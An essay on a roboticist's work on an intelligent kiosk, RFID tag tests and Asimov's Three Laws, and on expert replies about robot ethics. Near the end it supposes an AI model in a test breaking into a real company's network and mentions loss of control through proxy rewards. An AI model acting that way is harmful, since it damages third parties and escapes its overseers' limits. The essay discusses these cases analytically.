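The speech work reached the public through MIKI, the Memphis Intelligent Kiosk Initiative. MIKI was a 50-inch touchscreen in the lobby of the FedEx Institute of Technology, with a camera, a microphone and an animated character. It greeted people who came near, and they could ask aloud about events, research groups, staff or directions to a room. McCauley and D'Mello considered its ability to handle informal questions the main advance over earlier kiosks such as MACK, which relied on fixed grammar rules.

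When a visitor asked "can you tell me about John Doe?", MIKI used keywords and LSA to classify the question as a request for information about a person. It put the name into a ready-made database query and, if exactly one record matched, displayed that person's page. If several matched, it could ask a follow-up question. For directions, it showed a small glowing ball moving through a three-dimensional model of the building while the character explained the route.

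Speech recognition was the weak point. The team used Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program designed to be trained on one person's voice, because they were short of time and already had software that worked with it. To make it usable by strangers, they limited its vocabulary to common words that visitors were likely to use and the names in the kiosk's database. McCauley and D'Mello estimated that this gave about 60% accuracy, but called the figure "purely speculation". If it refers to single words, and errors are independent, the program would get every word of a five-word question right only about 8% of the time (0.6 to the fifth power).

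The visitors' behavior surprised the team. People who had heard about the kiosk often began with "hello", which it could not answer. Others stood in front of it without realizing they could touch it or talk to it, especially when it was playing a promotional video like the other screens in the building. One passer-by stopped and waved at the character, but it did not wave back. On about five occasions, an error exposed the Windows desktop and someone used it to surf the web or play solitaire. The team then put a blank window behind the main one, and this happened much less often.

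These observations were informal, but the project was meant to produce more systematic ones. *Smart Product Enables Industry-Leading Research on Intelligent Kiosks* (2006), a trade notice about the company that supplied the touch panel, describes MIKI as a three-year project that would use recordings to study how visitors look for information. In *Finding information and finding locations in a multimodal interface* (2007), Kim, McCauley and Polkosky report that usability tests found good design in several areas but deficiencies in the speech interaction and the 3D map. Users' gender and technical background also seemed to affect how they perceived the tasks. Combining speech, graphics and an animated character made the system harder to test, and the developers wanted better instruments for doing so.

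The 24-page book chapter *MIKI* (McCauley, D'Mello and colleagues, 2008) again covered the kiosk and its usability. Both online bibliographies omit this chapter and the 2007 study.

### Lego robots and radio tags

In 2006 McCauley and four co-authors published a paper on using Lego robots to teach programming "objects first", which means students learn from the start to build programs out of objects that combine data with the operations that act on it. A robot makes a natural first example because it has a state, such as its speed, and a set of things it can do. RankDBLP lists the co-authors as Jim Greer, David Mills, Jeffrey Robertson and Allen Thomas. There is no public documentation of how the lessons went or whether students learned more than in an ordinary course.

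McCauley's best-documented applied project was a study of RFID tags, small chips with antennas that transmit an identifying code when a reader sends them a radio signal. Companies hoped to use the tags to track goods automatically, but each cost about 13 cents even in bulk, while a barcode was almost free. In *Impact of Position and Orientation of RFID Tags* (2008), D'Mello, Mathews and colleagues measured how reliably a reader could detect the tags. Brother Industries and Steelcase funded the work.

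The team ran the first experiment in a chamber that kept out most radio interference. They fixed tags of four types to a styrofoam block, rotated the block, and tried to read the tag 20 times at each setting. They also weakened the signal in steps to imitate greater distance. The error rate rose roughly in a straight line as the signal weakened, and no tag worked once the reduction exceeded about 9 decibels. At angles between 50 and 130 degrees, far from the tags' best angle, the team got no valid reads even at full signal. A customer whose reader stood at right angles to the supplier's could therefore miss every tag in a shipment.

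The results for horizontal rotation are less clear because D'Mello and colleagues contradict themselves. They write that the tags did best at 0 and 180 degrees, but also that the tags did not respond at all between 120 and 240 degrees.

For the second experiment, the team built a robot that ran on rails near the ceiling of an empty room. Its arm carried each tag to 1,050 positions. At each position, the reader tried to read the tag 20 times at each of 25 frequencies, for a total of 525,000 attempts per tag. The robot followed a preset pattern, unlike the agents McCauley had designed, which chose their own actions. The tags did poorly within 8 inches of the antenna and best between about 16 and 48 inches away. Near the back wall, 75% to 85% of attempts failed.

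D'Mello and colleagues point out that those averages understate how well the tags would work in use, because a reader that sweeps through all the frequencies needs a response on only one of them. On the other hand, the room was empty, without the metal shelves, machinery and people found in a real warehouse. D'Mello and colleagues doubted that companies would adopt the technology widely in the near term. They had tested only one reader, with its antenna in one place, and none of the newer "Gen 2" tags already on the market.

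## How did McCauley come to write about robot ethics, and what did the papers argue?

McCauley began reading Isaac Asimov's robot stories in high school. He returned to them as an adult, when he was working with robots himself, and also read some of Asimov's essays, where he found that Asimov fully expected engineers to build the Three Laws into real robots. McCauley explains on his University of Memphis page about the laws that Asimov expected this because he thought they only spelled out the safety measures that go into any human tool, not out of vanity. McCauley began to wonder whether Asimov was right, and whether other researchers had ever seriously considered how to implement the laws.

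### The laws and the fear behind them

Asimov formulated the laws in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell, as Clarke recounts in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993). According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, he first stated all three in "Runaround", a story in the March 1942 issue of the magazine *Astounding*. In paraphrase, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
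2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

When the laws conflict, the robot must follow the one with higher priority. It must refuse an order to hurt someone, but under the Second Law it apparently has to obey an order to take itself apart. In the stories, the laws are physically built into the robot's brain, so it can't choose to ignore them.

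The robots still have to interpret the laws. In Asimov's first robot story, a robot called Robbie snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Clarke points out that a robot that refused to risk any harm would often be unable to act, so robots have to judge how far they may bend the First Law. McCauley noticed that although nearly every plot depends on some weakness in the laws, the situations are so unusual that the laws seem almost perfect to readers.

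Asimov wrote these stories to counter what he called the Frankenstein complex, the public's fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers. An essay on the Aberystwyth University website quotes one of his definitions, "the unreasoning human fear of robots". In the abstract of a 2007 poster, McCauley described it in more religious terms, as a fear of human-made technology when it enters what people think of as God's domain. Asimov's reply to both kinds of fear was that robots are artifacts whose makers should think about their dangers, just as knives have hilts and stairs have banisters. In a 1980 essay that Inside Science quotes, he wrote that a robot should meet safety standards like any other machine.

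Barthelmess and Furbach (2014), in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, object that the laws imply that robots are dangerous, since their makers need protection from them. Asimov could have accepted this, because a hilt also implies that a knife is sharp. But it makes the laws a poor way to reassure people, because someone who isn't already worried about robots killing people may start to worry on hearing that each robot has a rule against it.

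### What McCauley asked, and what five researchers replied

McCauley emailed a handful of researchers he had met or whose papers he knew. He wrote that the public seemed to fear intelligent robots, and that the media, especially Hollywood, fed this fear. He explained that Asimov had meant his laws to be constraints at such a low level of a robot's brain that the robot could not break them. He asked how feasible it might be to build them into future robots.

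The emails probably went out by early June 2006. Aaron Sloman, one of the recipients, put up a web page about the laws shortly after the exchange, and McCauley retrieved the page on June 9, 2006, according to his journal article.

Almost everyone replied, and McCauley posted five of the answers with permission. All five respondents were academics, two of them at Carnegie Mellon University. McCauley later called the responses "unscientific", and they can't show what roboticists in general thought, but they do contain arguments. None of the five thought engineers could build Asimov's laws into robots as he had written them.

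Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College argued that most robots of the time couldn't look at a person and recognize a person, which was the easiest concept the laws required. They would also need to understand "harm", "self" and "intentions", and to predict the results of their actions. Even if a robot could do all this, its behavior would emerge from many lower-level systems, and nobody would know where among them to put a rule. Blank compared the task to performing brain surgery to stop people from breaking the law. He thought such a robot would follow spoken rules about as well as humans do.

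James Kuffner, one of the two at Carnegie Mellon, had a similar worry about the words, because computers deal with logical and numerical problems and someone would first have to express "come to harm" in those terms. McCauley's email had "harm" where Asimov wrote "injure" in the first half of the First Law, but "come to harm" is Asimov's own phrase.

Maja Matarić of the University of Southern California wrote that roboticists all know the laws but don't take them seriously enough to put them in textbooks. The software that keeps a robot safe is complex and distributed, and it doesn't break down easily into a hierarchy of rules. She added that the laws' general goals are a priority for any robot that interacts with people.

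David Bourne, also at Carnegie Mellon, thought the deeper problem was that no robot can be certain what its actions will do. A robot arm can check whether a person is in the way before it moves fast, but it may fail to see them. The check is also an action, and its consequences might need checking too. Bourne thought the robot should check anyway.

Asimov had already dealt with part of this problem. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), which McCauley cites, a detective rewords the First Law so that it covers only harm the robot knows about. This removes the demand for certainty but leaves a loophole, because a murderer can divide the steps of a poisoning among several robots so that none of them knows it is contributing to a murder.

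Bourne also disliked the Third Law because it expects a robot to sacrifice itself on command, which assumes that whoever gives the order knows best. People often make mistakes when they program machines, so Bourne thought it right that most robots refuse commands to move faster or push harder than their design allows.

Sloman, at the University of Birmingham, asked whether anyone *should* implement the laws, which he called "a form of racialism or speciesism". He saw no reason to hold a robot to different ethical rules from a person if it was as intelligent and had as many friends and dependents. He had written about cruelty to robots as early as 1978. He also found the laws vague and liable to contradict themselves. A parent may forcibly restrain a child who is about to do something dangerous, but the same act by a stranger might count as harm. Protecting one person can also hurt another.

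Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, likewise rejected the laws as a basis for machine ethics. Sloman's moral objection applies only to robots that are like people in the ways that matter, and none of the robots in the replies were close to that. He wrote that designers of all other robots have the same responsibilities as someone who designs a nuclear power plant or a giant dam.

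Of these objections, the ones about concepts have held up worst. Blank and Kuffner were writing about machines for which a programmer would have had to define "harm" formally, whereas a language model can take the laws in ordinary English. Blank's guess about spoken rules was a better forecast. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a paper on using science fiction to improve robot behavior, includes the laws among its "constitutions", or written sets of rules, along with Asimov's later version, which adds a "Zeroth Law" protecting humanity as a whole. But a model that can read a rule isn't bound by it in the way Asimov imagined.

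### The three papers of 2007

McCauley presented the first paper, *Countering the Frankenstein Complex*, as a poster at Stanford in March 2007. The AAAI symposium, *Multidisciplinary Collaboration for Socially Assistive Robotics*, was for people who build robots to help others through social contact, and who therefore had an interest in whether the public would accept such machines. According to its abstract, the poster presents historical evidence of the fear, gives reasons why it is unfounded, and suggests how the AI community could help reduce it.

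The abstract also contains a complaint that several people had recently made a name for themselves partly by "fanning this flame", but it doesn't identify them. McCauley's journal article cites popular works by Bill Joy, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Kevin Warwick, all of whom had written about machines that overtake people or merge with them, so he may have had some of these writers in mind.

The second paper, for an AAAI workshop, is about the email replies. In the abstract, McCauley predicts that public fear will be the biggest hurdle for intelligent robots and says that laboratories should take it into account, especially those building fully autonomous humanoids. He concludes from the replies that the Three Laws are impractical, and argues that roboticists should instead hold themselves to a standard, similar to physicians' Hippocratic Oath, that preserves the spirit of the laws.

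The journal article *AI Armageddon and the Three Laws of Robotics* covers the same topics in twelve pages of *Ethics and Information Technology*. It also argues against the idea that robots will rebel, and suggests ways to build safety constraints into them. The abstract mentions both but doesn't give the steps of the argument or describe the constraints.

Robot ethics was in the news in 2007. In March the South Korean government announced a charter of robot ethics, and Loughlin (2007) remarked in *Pandora's box*, an editorial in the journal *Industrial Robot*, on how much press coverage the drafting of "Robot Laws" was getting. McCauley also cites three essays from *3 Laws Unsafe*, a website that the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organization, set up around the 2004 film *I, Robot* to persuade people that Asimov's laws would not keep them safe. In one of the essays, G. Worley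 calls the laws unethical, as Sloman did.

### Was public fear the biggest hurdle?

Other roboticists have shared McCauley's worry. *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home* (2019), about a competition for household robots, describes the Frankenstein complex as a direct problem for machines that have to operate among people and use the same appliances. Its authors blame news stories about lost jobs and films with hostile humanoids. They add that enthusiastic coverage can also do damage by leading people to expect more than robots can do.

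This still shows only what roboticists believe about the public, not how many people reject robots out of fear. Visitors were friendly enough to MIKI, McCauley's own talking kiosk, and its weak point was speech recognition, so fear evidently didn't hold that project back. A kiosk is much less threatening than a humanoid, though, so this doesn't refute McCauley.

Robin Murphy came to a similar view through her work with rescue robots in the field. In *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a post from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), she writes that the limiting factor was the poor fit between the robots and their users' abilities. She says it makes her ill when graduate students talk about getting perfect interaction by following Asimov's laws.

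### An oath for the people who build robots

Two years after McCauley's papers, Murphy and David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, published their own replacement for the laws. Like McCauley, they moved responsibility from the robot to people. They objected mainly that the First Law makes the robot responsible for safety, when legally a robot is a product and its owner or manufacturer is liable.

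Under their first alternative law, people may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people in a way that suits their roles. It might ignore a hacker, for example, or politely ask for a superior's confirmation when someone gives an order beyond their authority. The third gives a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and doesn't violate the other two.

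Murphy and Woods attach practical demands to these laws. They want robots to carry recorders like an aircraft's black box, and to stop or return home when they lose their signal. They want developers to ask themselves what a group of experts would write about their professionalism after an accident. As an example of the culture they want to change, they cite a Carnegie Mellon team that set out in 1995 to cross the United States in a self-driving car without all the necessary permissions. The authorities stopped the team in Kansas.

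Bourne wrote that most robots refuse commands that would damage them, but Murphy and Woods were surprised at how many expensive commercial robots lacked such protection. They may have been thinking of different robots from Bourne, since many of their examples are mobile machines operated remotely.

An oath is much weaker than this. Licensing boards and malpractice suits help enforce medical ethics, but a roboticist who broke a promise to do no harm would have faced neither. An oath also binds individuals, while companies and armies decide what most robots are for. In Brookings' *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (2009), P. W. Singer, a specialist on modern warfare, points out that the military pays for much of robotics research and wants robots that can kill and won't take orders from just anyone. An engineer who follows the spirit of the First Law would have to turn that money down,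 and someone else would probably take it.

Still, McCauley was right about where to put the responsibility, and others soon reached the same conclusion. Singer asks in the same article where a young roboticist could find the field's code of ethics. In Britain, a workshop sponsored by two research councils drew up principles that name humans, not robots, as the responsible agents. Winfield (2011), in *Revisiting Asimov*, writes that the group wanted to encourage responsibility among roboticists and hoped that public trust would follow. McCauley had also linked roboticists' behavior to how much the public fears their work. The idea of an oath has survived too, though the headline of D'Agostino's *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* (2022) includes the answer "Maybe. Maybe not."

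Mary Shelley's novel supports McCauley's remedy better than it supports Asimov's label, because it can be read as a warning about careless inventors. As the Aberystwyth University essay points out, Frankenstein's creature is not evil to begin with. It turns violent after its maker runs away from it and others reject it, and Frankenstein accepts responsibility only when it is too late.

### Was the fear unfounded?

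In 2007, the fear of what McCauley called a "marauding species of homicidal robots" was easy to dismiss. According to Blank, most robots could not even tell that a person was a person. Sloman expected the threat from robots to stay tiny for the foreseeable future, partly because progress in AI was hard. He also thought more intelligent machines would be less likely to behave dreadfully, because they would have "far better goals to pursue".

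But a machine can do serious damage without being homicidal. Suppose testers ask an AI model to break into a simulated computer network and mistakenly leave it connected to the internet. If the model assumes everything it finds is part of the simulation, it may break into a real company's systems while doing what it was told.

*The Naked Sun* contains a similar case, in which a robot could break the First Law because it is wrong about who could get hurt. The detective warns that a warship with a robotic brain and no crew might assume that other ships were empty too, and kill people while believing it had obeyed the law.

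The best reply on McCauley's behalf is that a break-in of this kind would be a failure of engineering and supervision, not a rebellion. The model would be working on the task people had given it, and the testers would have made the error that let it out. He could fairly say that Hollywood had taught people to watch for malice when they should have watched for carelessness. McCauley wanted roboticists to accept personal responsibility for their machines.

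That reply answers worries about accidents, but not every worry. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, has long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. One of his concerns is that training rewards systems for what is easy to measure, which may not be what people want. This concern doesn't depend on AI hating humans or on people trespassing on God's domain. Christiano could turn out to be wrong, but his concern isn't "unreasoning", because it rests on a specialist's argument about how training works.

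*Between Fear and Desire, the Monster Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports that rapid progress in AI has led to serious debate about adopting Asimov's laws in reality. Open Forum's *Could Asimov's laws avoid an AI Chernobyl?* discusses them in connection with possible AI disasters. McCauley's correspondents had given good reasons not to rely on the laws almost twenty years earlier.

### Did the agent work lead to the ethics work?

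McCauley doesn't say so himself. He credits Asimov and his own interest in robots, and his email to the researchers mentions robotics but not "conscious" software or Franklin. Seven of the journal article's 27 references are to Asimov, and none is to a paper by Franklin or McCauley. John Holland's 1975 book on adaptation, a founding work on genetic algorithms, is the one reference that recalls McCauley's student project with simulated robots.

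Any closer link is inference, but McCauley was unusually well placed to understand the replies. IDA had to weigh a sailor's wishes against the Navy's needs, a modest example of the conflicts Sloman described. The neural schema mechanism, McCauley's own learning agent, illustrates Blank's point about where to put a rule. Its designer could build in the First Law as a strong drive to avoid hurting people, but that drive would compete with all the others, including goals the agent had learned for itself, and a large enough value elsewhere in the network could outweigh it.

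The same design is also a reason to doubt Sloman's confidence in intelligent machines. An agent of this kind learns to value whatever helps it satisfy the drives it started with. If it became better at learning, it would get better at satisfying those drives, whether or not they were good.
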